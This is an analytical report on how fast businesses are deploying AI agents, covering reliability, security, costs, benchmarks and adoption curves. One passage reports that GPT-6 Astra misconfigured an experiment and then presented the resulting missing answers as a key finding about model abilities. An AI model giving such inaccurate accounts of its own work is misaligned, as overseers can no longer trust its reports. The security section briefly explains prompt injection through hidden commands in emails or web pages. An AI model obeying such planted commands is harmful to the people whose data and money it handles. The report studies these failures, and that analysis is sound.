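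Anthropic's main argument for the change is that manual approval had become a reflex. Users accepted 97% of requests for permission, although they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are safe. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers more direct evidence. In its experiment, people who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up approved 40% of those that overstepped the task (96 of 238).

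Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising agents demanding, even when their workload had fallen. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

The 73% from February is therefore weak evidence that people would catch a serious error today. It describes customers' own products, which the new default does not directly affect, but a careless click counts as human involvement in that figure just as a careful review does. Automated checks do not get tired and may well stop more bad actions than people do. However, a flaw in an automated check could affect every session that relies on it, while a tired reviewer's mistake affects only one.

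## What slows the move from trial to routine use?

Many organisations have tried agents but don't yet use them regularly. In McKinsey's survey, more of the smaller organisations were testing agents than scaling them. People who build agents worry most about reliability. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that 38% ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top concern, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. Security, old software, liability, cost and the way companies organise work also slow adoption, and better models help with some of these much more than with others.

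### How small errors add up

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long jobs. Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and a single failure spoils the result. The job then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step job succeeds about 90% of the time, but a 100-step job only about 37%. Raising *p* to 99.9% brings the 100-step job to about 90%.

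This simple calculation leaves out error correction. Suppose an automatic check catches nine errors in ten, and the agent then tries the step again. At 99% accuracy, the check misses an error in 0.1% of steps, and in about 0.009% it catches the error but the second try also fails. A 100-step job then succeeds about 90% of the time, roughly the same as for an unchecked agent that makes a tenth as many errors.

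An error can be corrected only if someone notices it while there is still time to undo it. Programmers can test code within minutes, but most of the agents Pan and colleagues studied had no such quick feedback. One team's agent prepared requests for insurance approval, and the team learned of errors only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Retrying can also do harm, such as when an agent wrongly concludes that a payment failed and pays the supplier twice.

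Errors are also not always independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start can carry out every later step perfectly and still produce something useless. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Retrying any later step would not have helped, because the error was in the setup.

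### Short runs and fixed routines

Companies deal with unreliable agents mainly by giving them less to do at a time. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. Of these systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set the order of the work in advance. One team's insurance agent, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then checked whether the treatment was necessary, then identified risks.

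Many teams also limited what the agent could change. One agent investigated faults in a company's systems and wrote reports, but engineers made the repairs. About half of the surveyed systems served their own company's employees, who can often catch a mistake before it reaches a customer.

The sample came largely through the researchers' professional networks and includes only agents that had reached at least a pilot, so it reveals little about projects that companies abandoned. It is also old, since the teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and coding agents have since gone far beyond ten steps. Many Codex users have requested jobs that would take a person a full day, and Claude Code no longer asks most users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the company's November 2026 model as able to work for days and direct more than a thousand other agents.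 The ten-step figure is therefore out of date for programming, but it may still be roughly right for work such as insurance approvals, where errors take longer to show.

### How well agents do real work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects from many industries. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, and human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's.

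By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which used newer models and stronger supporting software. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. But a client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would still have to check all the work to find the nearly three in five projects that were unacceptable.

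Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The outputs of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees, but Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues warn that the 65% score doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the newest models had not reached the employee standard either.

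These results are compatible with the Remote Labor Index, because the 41.3% is the share of whole projects an agent did well enough to be accepted, while the 65% is partial credit for work nobody would have accepted as finished. Epoch's test is also small and reflects one employer's standards.

Agents' performance varies widely between kinds of work. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. The best combination of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64 out of 100, but the same model scored 53 in Codex. Average scores ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources. Newer models would presumably do better, but a company still can't assume that an agent that works well in one department will work well in another.

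An employer can't assume that an agent will do equally well on the same task twice. ShellBench, a test of everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and bills, runs each task three times under identical conditions. The top-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have been right about 91% of the time on each attempt. That is a good average, but an employer would still need to check the answers.

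### What a 50% success rate hides

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. To develop it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the upper limit of its abilities was hard to estimate.

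Few employers would accept a 50% failure rate, and requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there are no data for 95% or 99% success, which would matter more to many businesses.

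The compounding model gives a rough idea of what such data might look like. If an AI model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply 99% success only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. The 14-minute figure is probably too high, because the same assumption gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above the 25 that METR measured. Under this assumption, raising success on a given task from 50% to 99% would take about six doublings of the horizon, or two years at the recent rate of one doubling every four months.

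The trend may not be so regular. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

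METR's original tasks were also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes, from METR's own list of limitations, that a computer could score all of the tasks, none involved other agents, and few penalised a single mistake heavily. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly answers this criticism. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, but when they had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful. Reliability will probably stop being a barrier first in work that computers can check.

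### Security and permissions

An agent that handles honest information reliably can still be unsafe when someone tries to manipulate it. A language model reads its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so an outsider can hide a command in an email or a web page that the agent may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker stands to gain more from an agent that can read and do more.

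In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the deployed systems retrieved confidential data. Yet the teams they interviewed prioritized quality over security and relied mostly on restrictions, such as letting an agent read records but not change them. These restrictions offer real protection, but they also prevent agents from taking over some tasks, such as issuing refunds. Security concerns may therefore limit what companies let agents do more than how many agents they run.

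Ordinary success rates don't capture this risk. In ShellBench, whose tasks include phishing messages, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts and in about 10% of those that produced broadly the right result. In one task, they failed to conceal a confidential access code in 18.6% of attempts. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts.

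Better models should make fewer careless mistakes and recognise more attacks, but attackers will use better models too. Companies will still have to decide what permissions to give their agents. One team studied by Pan and colleagues gave its agent the same access as the person using it. But many employees can open far more files than they need, and an agent could go through all of them in an afternoon.

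### Old software and scattered data

An agent needs access to the systems where the work is done. Many companies keep their records in several programs, some decades old, that weren't designed to exchange information with an AI model. In five of Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies, older systems and their security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

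Models that operate a computer through its screen can avoid part of this problem because they don't need a special connection to each program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can fill in online forms and update customer records. In OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

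Following one piece of work through several systems is harder. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave agents jobs of this kind in areas such as human resources and customer service, then checked whether the databases ended up in the right state. The best model, Fable 5, succeeded in 51% of the jobs. Progress has been quick on AutomationBench, another test of business workflows, where Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% compared with 31.4% for Fable 5.1. But no model can look up information that was never recorded, such as a discount that a salesperson agreed over the phone.

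### Liability and insurance

A company generally can't avoid responsibility for a mistake by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave incorrect information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but an agent that signs contracts or moves money could cost its owner far more.

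Insurance could make losses from agents bearable, but the risk is hard to price. Insurers estimate future claims from past ones, but agents are new and change with every model update. Correlated failure is a more fundamental problem. Fire insurance works because houses in different towns rarely burn down on the same night, whereas a flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer has to hold more capital against that possibility, charge more, or exclude it from the policy. A more reliable model would reduce ordinary claims but wouldn't remove this risk.

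It is unclear how many projects have been stopped by concerns about liability. Developers gave compliance and governance low priority, which suggests that liability is a minor barrier. But most of them were technical staff, who may never have heard of projects that their company's lawyers turned down.

### Running costs and checking costs

McKinsey found that operating costs already limit some companies' use of AI. Whether an agent saves money depends on how often it succeeds as well as on the price of tokens. If a person has to redo every failed job from scratch, the agent saves money only when running it and checking its work cost less than its success rate multiplied by the cost of having a person do the job. For an average $600 project in the Remote Labor Index, that limit was $15 when the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. The best agent now succeeds 41.3% of the time, which raises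 the limit to $248.

Models are also getting cheaper. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The cost of checking agents' work falls more slowly as long as people do the checking. Of the deployed systems for which Pan and colleagues have data, 74% relied on human evaluation. The teams they interviewed considered the cost of running models negligible compared with the pay of the doctors and engineers whose time the systems saved.

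Costs matter more for difficult, open-ended work. METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and the models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. More recent models would probably do better, though a shortage of computing capacity could slow the fall in prices.

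### Reorganising work around agents

Adding an agent to an existing process may save little time. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days, nine of them spent waiting for someone to look at it. Even if an agent did the remaining day's work instantly, the claim would still take nine days. To save more time, the company has to change who approves what and when, but Pan and colleagues found that most teams had fitted their agents into existing procedures.

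Companies also need criteria for judging an agent's work. In a survey of 27 AI product companies, Lu and colleagues found that about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating their agents, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a Faster, Please! commentary on METR's results, argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Frequent new models can add to the work of evaluating agents. In Lu and colleagues' survey, 63% of companies had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and one team studied by Pan and colleagues kept old models running because newer ones could break its agent.

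Habits can change quickly with enough support, as they did when OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff started using Codex. A bank that also had to rewrite its controls and retrain thousands of people would need much longer.

### Why deployment could jump

Better models reduce errors, lower the cost of a task and make old software easier to use. They help only partly with security, and they don't settle who pays for a mistake or reorganise a company. Most jobs need all of these problems solved, so progress on one may have little visible effect while another remains.

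A company might hand over a job only if the agent is reliable, secure, insured, affordable and able to reach the data. If each of these five conditions holds for half of all jobs, independently of the others, companies can hand over only 3% of jobs. If each holds for 90%, they can hand over 59%. The shares multiply, as the success rates of individual steps do in a long task. Long tasks often fail for this reason, but here the effect helps agents, because the number of jobs open to them grows nineteenfold when each share less than doubles.

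Quality has a similar threshold. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as models meet the last few requirements. Many companies could pass such a threshold at about the same time because they use the same few models, and those already running pilots have done much of the work needed to connect the models.

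The jump would be smaller if companies that remove one barrier tend to remove the others too. If half of all jobs are at well-run companies that meet all five conditions, and the other half are at companies that meet none, raising the share of jobs that meet each condition to 90% would less than double the number open to agents. Companies also renew their software and insurance at different times. Sudden growth is therefore more likely in one kind of work, or among one software supplier's customers, than across the whole economy.

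For now, the barriers delay systemic risk by keeping many agents on short tasks with limited permissions. Companies, insurers and regulators therefore see few of the failures that agents with wider powers would cause. People could learn from small accidents and adjust the controls if the barriers came down gradually. But if several came down within a few months, thousands of companies could give similar agents access to money and customer records before anyone had much experience of how they fail. The danger would be greatest if reliability improved faster than security, because people would have good reason to stop checking agents that attackers could still mislead.

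## What do adoption curves say about the speed of deployment?

An adoption curve shows the share of possible users who have adopted a technology over time. For most successful technologies it looks like a stretched S, rising slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again as the last users join. If agents follow such a curve, early figures should help predict when most companies will use them, but how much they help depends on where the curve levels off, which nobody knows in advance.

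The usual formula for the S is the logistic function:

*P*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

*P*(*t*) is the share of users at time *t*. *K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *b* is the slope, which sets how fast the share rises, and *m* is the date when it reaches half the ceiling. Under this formula, the ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that will adopt later grows by the same factor every year.

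### Why adoption takes this shape

One explanation is that adoption pays for some firms sooner than for others. Suppose every firm knows about agents and adopts them as soon as the savings exceed the setup cost. The cost is the same for all firms but the savings vary, with most firms near the middle of the range. While the cost is high, only the few firms with very large savings adopt. As it falls through the middle of the range, many firms adopt within a short time, leaving only those with little to gain.

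The other explanation is imitation. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, describes how the economist Edwin Mansfield developed it in the 1960s. Firms learn about a technology from others that already use it. If a share *P* of firms have adopted and firms meet at random, new adoptions are proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which reflects how often a user meets a non-user. Such meetings are rare both when few firms have adopted and when few are left to adopt, and the resulting adoption curve is exactly logistic.

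The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of new products, extends the logistic curve to include buyers who don't need to see others adopt first. The rate of adoption is (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*), where *F* is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, *p* is the strength of outside influences such as advertising, and *q* is the strength of imitation. When *p* is zero, the model reduces to the logistic curve.

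Both explanations produce an S-curve, so its shape alone can't show which is right. Imitation can keep adoption growing even if the technology stops improving. If firms instead adopt when it pays, a sudden price cut or jump in reliability can bring in many at once, and adoption stalls when the improvements stop. McKinsey's results for agents fit this second pattern somewhat better. Use grew among large organisations, which can spread the cost of setting up agents over more work, but hardly changed among smaller ones, even though they had plenty of large ones to copy. Imitation could still explain this if small firms mainly copy each other.

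### A curve through two points

McKinsey found that 27% of large organisations were scaling agents in 2025 and 40% in 2026. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters rose from 27:73 (0.37) to 40:60 (0.67), a factor of 1.8. At 80% adoption the ratio would be 4, six times its 2026 value. If the surveys were exactly a year apart and every large organisation will eventually use agents, three more years of growth at the same rate would multiply the ratio by 5.8, so adoption would reach 80% about three years after the 2026 survey.

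With a ceiling of 60%, the same two results give a steeper curve that never reaches 80%.

| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% | 27% |
| 2026 | 40% | 40% |
| 2027 | 55% | 50% |
| 2028 | 68% | 55% |
| 2029 | 80% | 58% |

Both curves pass exactly through the two data points, so those points cannot distinguish these cases. A third might not either, because the predictions for 2027 are only five percentage points apart, and sampling error in a survey of about 600 large organisations can shift the result by four points either way. Sampling error also makes the date uncertain. If the true figure for 2026 were 44%, the curve with the higher ceiling would reach 80% in just over two years, while at 36% it would take nearly five.

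The formula gives no date for smaller organisations because their share stayed at about 22%, which makes the estimated slope zero. Their adoption may have reached a ceiling for the time being, or it may not have started to grow.

Even a technology's position on the curve depends on what a survey counts. The US estimates that Allen compared ranged from 18% to 78%. If the ceiling is 100%, the fastest growth is still ahead at 18% but well past at 78%.

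A fitted curve can still be useful for a year or two. In 2025, Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted a curve to Ramp's data, which at the time showed nearly 40% of businesses paying for AI. The curve projected about 80% by 2028, which implies between 55% and 61% by September 2026, depending on whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year. Ramp's figure for September 2026 was 55.9%. The comparison is only approximate, because Epoch reweighted the data to resemble American business as a whole.

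### How quickly earlier technologies spread

The 60% ceiling in the example is plausible. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid corn, then a new kind of seed, across American farming districts, and summarised the differences between districts by starting date, slope and ceiling. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas they levelled off at 30–60%, because they were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

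Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed most of these differences to profit. Hybrids raised yields by 15–20% everywhere, so farmers on more productive land gained more bushels per acre and switched faster. Hybrids made up a tenth of the corn planted in parts of Iowa by 1936, but didn't reach that share in parts of Alabama and Georgia until after 1948. The South lagged partly because breeders had to develop separate seed for each locality and began where the market was largest. Griliches also warned that the level at which adoption stops growing can rise when the product improves, so if agent adoption levels off at 60% with today's models, it might not stay there.

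On Griliches's scale, a slope of 1 means that adoption rises from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years, and a slope of 0.5 means that it takes eight years. If the ceiling is 100%, the large organisations' slope is 0.59, which implies that the same rise takes about seven years.

Electric motors took much longer. David (1990) reports that they supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. By then, 45 years had passed since a factory first used an electric motor (Devine, 1983). These figures imply a slope of about 0.14, or 28 years to go from 12% to 88%.

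Much of the delay came because old factories still worked. Owners often added electric motors to existing shafts, each of which drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, usually in a new single-storey building.

The figures for electric motors measure their share of all factory power, while McKinsey counts an organisation as an adopter as soon as it is scaling agents in one business function. By McKinsey's rule, a factory that ran a single workshop on electricity in 1899 would have been an adopter. The figures therefore don't show that agents are spreading four times as fast as electric motors did.

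Technologies have also spread faster between countries over time. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer ones. For AI, the lag between rich countries is much shorter. The St. Louis Fed found that 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs in 2026, while the average in the European countries it surveyed was 32%. American use was about 32% in early 2025, so those countries are roughly a year behind.

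### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

The best-known modern comparison measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) used the Real-Time Population Survey and counted from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. It found that generative AI reached nearly 40% of adults in two years, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Most of this lead came from use at home. The researchers' explanation, quoted in VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds*, is that generative AI is cheaper and more portable than a PC was. At work, generative AI is spreading about as rapidly as PCs did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*.

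Generative AI use showed no sign of levelling off in the newest results, for the second quarter of 2026. 45.2% of employed adults used it for their job, up from 35.1% a year earlier (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Use for any purpose rose from 51.9% to 61.8% over the same period (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*).

Other surveys are less clear. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one survey shows a fall in use at work, and that only about a quarter of users use generative AI daily. In its data from seven countries, executives expect just 4% of firms, on balance, to start using AI over the next three years. Most of these executives say their firms already use AI, so this suggests that the share of firms using AI at all is nearing its ceiling, not that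 firms have nearly finished adopting agents.

### The productivity J-curve

Even if agents are spreading quickly, measured productivity may fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have explained this pattern, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company has ten of its 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around agents. The other 90 produce about 10% less than all 100 did before, so measured output per worker drops by 10%, although the company has built something valuable that the statistics don't record. The next year, all 100 return to ordinary work and output rises to 20% above its original level. Much of that jump comes from the previous year's redesign.

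*AI Deployment and Productivity* (Nomura and Tatsumi, 2026) argues that this is happening with generative AI, because firms devote substantial resources to adapting and official data may measure the cost poorly. Electrification followed a similar course. David and Wright found that growth in American manufacturing output outpaced growth in inputs by less than 1 percentage point a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 points a year between 1919 and 1929. They attribute the acceleration partly to electrification and partly to changes in the labour market.

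Low productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that agents are not spreading. It is also not evidence of a coming boom, because a technology that proved useless would produce the same early figures. In March 2026, the economist Alex Imas concluded in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised American data had begun to show gains from AI. But about nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect at their own firms.

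Systemic risks can arise before productivity gains do. An agent that can move money is a hazard from the day a company connects it to its bank account, even if it hasn't made anyone more productive, so someone who waited for the productivity statistics would recognize the risk late.

### The case that diffusion takes decades

The most influential case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades even if the models improve very fast. Before a new AI method affects the economy, companies have to build products, people have to choose to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and better models remove few of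 them.

Safety is one limit on the speed of deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The health software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

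Elsewhere the limit is how quickly people and organisations learn. Much of what a company knows is not written down, so developers may have to learn what works industry by industry, or even company by company. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the comparison with PCs. In August 2024, 40% of Americans used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours, and a chatbot costs far less to try than a PC did.

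In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues mainly that the boldest users set the pace, rather than the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution's involvement, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis predictor. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answer such figures with a medical association's survey, which found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides disagree about current adoption almost as much as about future adoption, largely because they count different things as use.

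### Whether agents are different

Agents might spread faster than electricity did because companies can get them through software they already have, their price falls quickly, and they can help install themselves.

Delivering agents through existing software removes a delay. A seed company had to breed a new hybrid for each region, whereas a software supplier can switch on an agent for all its customers in one update. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but argue that "deployment is not diffusion", by which they mean that making a product available is different from people using it in real work. They point out that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Similarly, hardly any of OpenAI's individual users had taken up its agent Codex by June 2026.

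But in the same example, use of the reasoning model rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, even though people's habits had barely changed. ChatGPT had begun choosing that model automatically when a question seemed to need it. Installed software therefore speeds up adoption a great deal if the supplier turns the agent on by default, but only a little if users have to seek it out.

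Falling prices have a mixed record of speeding up adoption. The real price of electricity in America dropped substantially after 1914, and David and Wright credit cheaper power with helping to drive the final shift to electric motors. They attribute the earlier slowness largely to the expense of replacing factories that still worked. Cheaper tokens likewise don't reduce the cost of retraining staff or rewriting procedures. Few of McKinsey's respondents said costs limited their use of agents, so lower prices will probably increase use among existing adopters more than they bring in new ones.

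If agents could do the integration work themselves, that would be the sharpest break with history, since electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. The AI Futures Project considers AI "near-trivial to integrate" because people can use it much as they would consult an assistant. This is true when people ask AI for advice, but less so when an agent has to update a company's records. In 2025 OpenAI was still sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. Agents have since become far better at programming, so they can write much of the code that connects one system to another. They can't decide who is responsible for their mistakes or persuade two departments to share data. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) relays a general objection from the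 trading firm Citadel Securities that a technology's ability to improve itself doesn't in itself speed up its adoption.

The title of that post suggests that new firms could displace slow organisations, since a start-up has no old procedures to rewrite. Electrification offers some support for this, because the gains of the 1920s came partly from new plants that companies designed for electricity. But building those plants took a decade of heavy investment, and a new bank or insurer also needs licences and customers.

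None of this makes a jump across the whole economy likely within a year or two. A supplier could still move its customers suddenly by changing a default setting, since they wouldn't have to decide anything. The argument about the boldest users is also stronger for risk than for economic growth. Growth depends on what most firms do, but a few large banks with poorly controlled agents could cause trouble even if everyone else held back. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) similarly concede in *AI as Normal Technology* that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before misusing it.

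### Breadth and depth

Most adoption curves measure breadth (the share of firms or people who use a technology at all), not depth (how much each of them uses it). When Iowa's farmers first tried hybrid corn, almost none planted it on all their corn acreage, and the typical trial covered only a small part. Hybrid acreage lagged behind the number of farmers who had tried the seed, and kept rising after most farmers had tried it.

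Generative AI is at a similar stage. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 14,000 American workers on which of their ten most important tasks they did with its help. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it. But at most 70% of the workers who do any given task used generative AI for it, and for three in five tasks, at most 20% did. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* similarly found that 65% of firms whose employees used AI limited it to three or fewer kinds of task.

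Bick and colleagues expect people to use generative AI for a wider range of tasks over time. People with more experience of it used it for more tasks, and workers whose jobs included a task that suited it well were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. Once someone has learned to use it for one purpose, learning the next takes less effort. But the survey covers chatbots as well as agents, and an agent needs new permissions for each new job, so the range of tasks may grow less smoothly for agents.

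The share of large organisations scaling agents is 40%, so it can grow at most two and a half times, but the amount each adopter uses has no such limit. OpenAI's token volume grew fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024, while ChatGPT's users roughly tripled. Epoch AI infers that tokens per user may have risen up to twentyfold, though longer answers could explain some of that.

Suppose the share of large organisations scaling agents doubled to 80% over three years, and each went from using them in three business functions to nine. The number of functions with agents would rise sixfold. If each function also gave its agents ten times as much work, the total work done by agents would grow sixtyfold, while the adoption curve would show only a doubling. Growth on that scale would depend on how much work people were willing to hand over and whether there were enough computer chips to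 do it.

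## What do forecasters expect, and how many agents could computers run?

Forecasts of the number of AI agents by 2028 range from tens of millions in the largest companies to more than a billion worldwide. Most come from firms that advise businesses on technology or sell it to them, and these firms seldom explain how they reached their numbers. Computer chip sales offer an independent check, because they are fairly well known and no agent can run without chips.

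### Forecasts by advisers and suppliers

Gartner (2025), an American technology advisory company, predicted that August that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% at the time. The deadline is now less than four weeks away. *Agentes de IA chegarão a 40% dos aplicativos corporativos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, still reported the 40% as a forecast at the end of September and gave no count of applications with agents.

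Even a count might not settle whether the forecast was right. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Gartner gives the forecast as "up to 40%", which a result of 10% would satisfy. The count also depends on which products qualify. Gartner reserves the word "agent" for software that can carry out complex tasks from start to finish, and complains that people often apply it to assistants that depend on human input. An application also counts whether or not anyone uses its agent. In one Gartner survey, only 22% of organisations had scaled AI of any kind across several business units or put AI first in how they work.

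In June, two months before the 40% forecast, Gartner (2025) predicted that 33% of business applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028. The August forecast was for a higher share, more than a year sooner. Gartner may have used a stricter definition in June, but it didn't explain the difference in either announcement.

The June announcement is better known for predicting that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or weak risk controls. Agents could still spread quickly if this happened, since a company that starts 100 projects and cancels 45 still has 55 left. Part of Gartner's reasoning is also dated, because it relied on the models of the time being unable to pursue complex goals on their own, and newer models have done far better on the Remote Labor Index. The announcement's main data come from a poll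 of 3,412 people at an online seminar, 19% of whom reported significant investment in agents, which is little help in estimating how many projects will fail.

Gartner (2026) predicted in May that 40% of enterprises would demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027, after incidents in real use exposed gaps in oversight. For that to happen, at least 40% of enterprises must have such agents. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in mid-2025, 75% were piloting or deploying agents of some kind or had already done so, but only 15% were even considering fully autonomous ones. If "autonomous" means roughly the same in both, the forecast implies that the agents most in need of supervision will spread rapidly before many companies demote them or shut them down.

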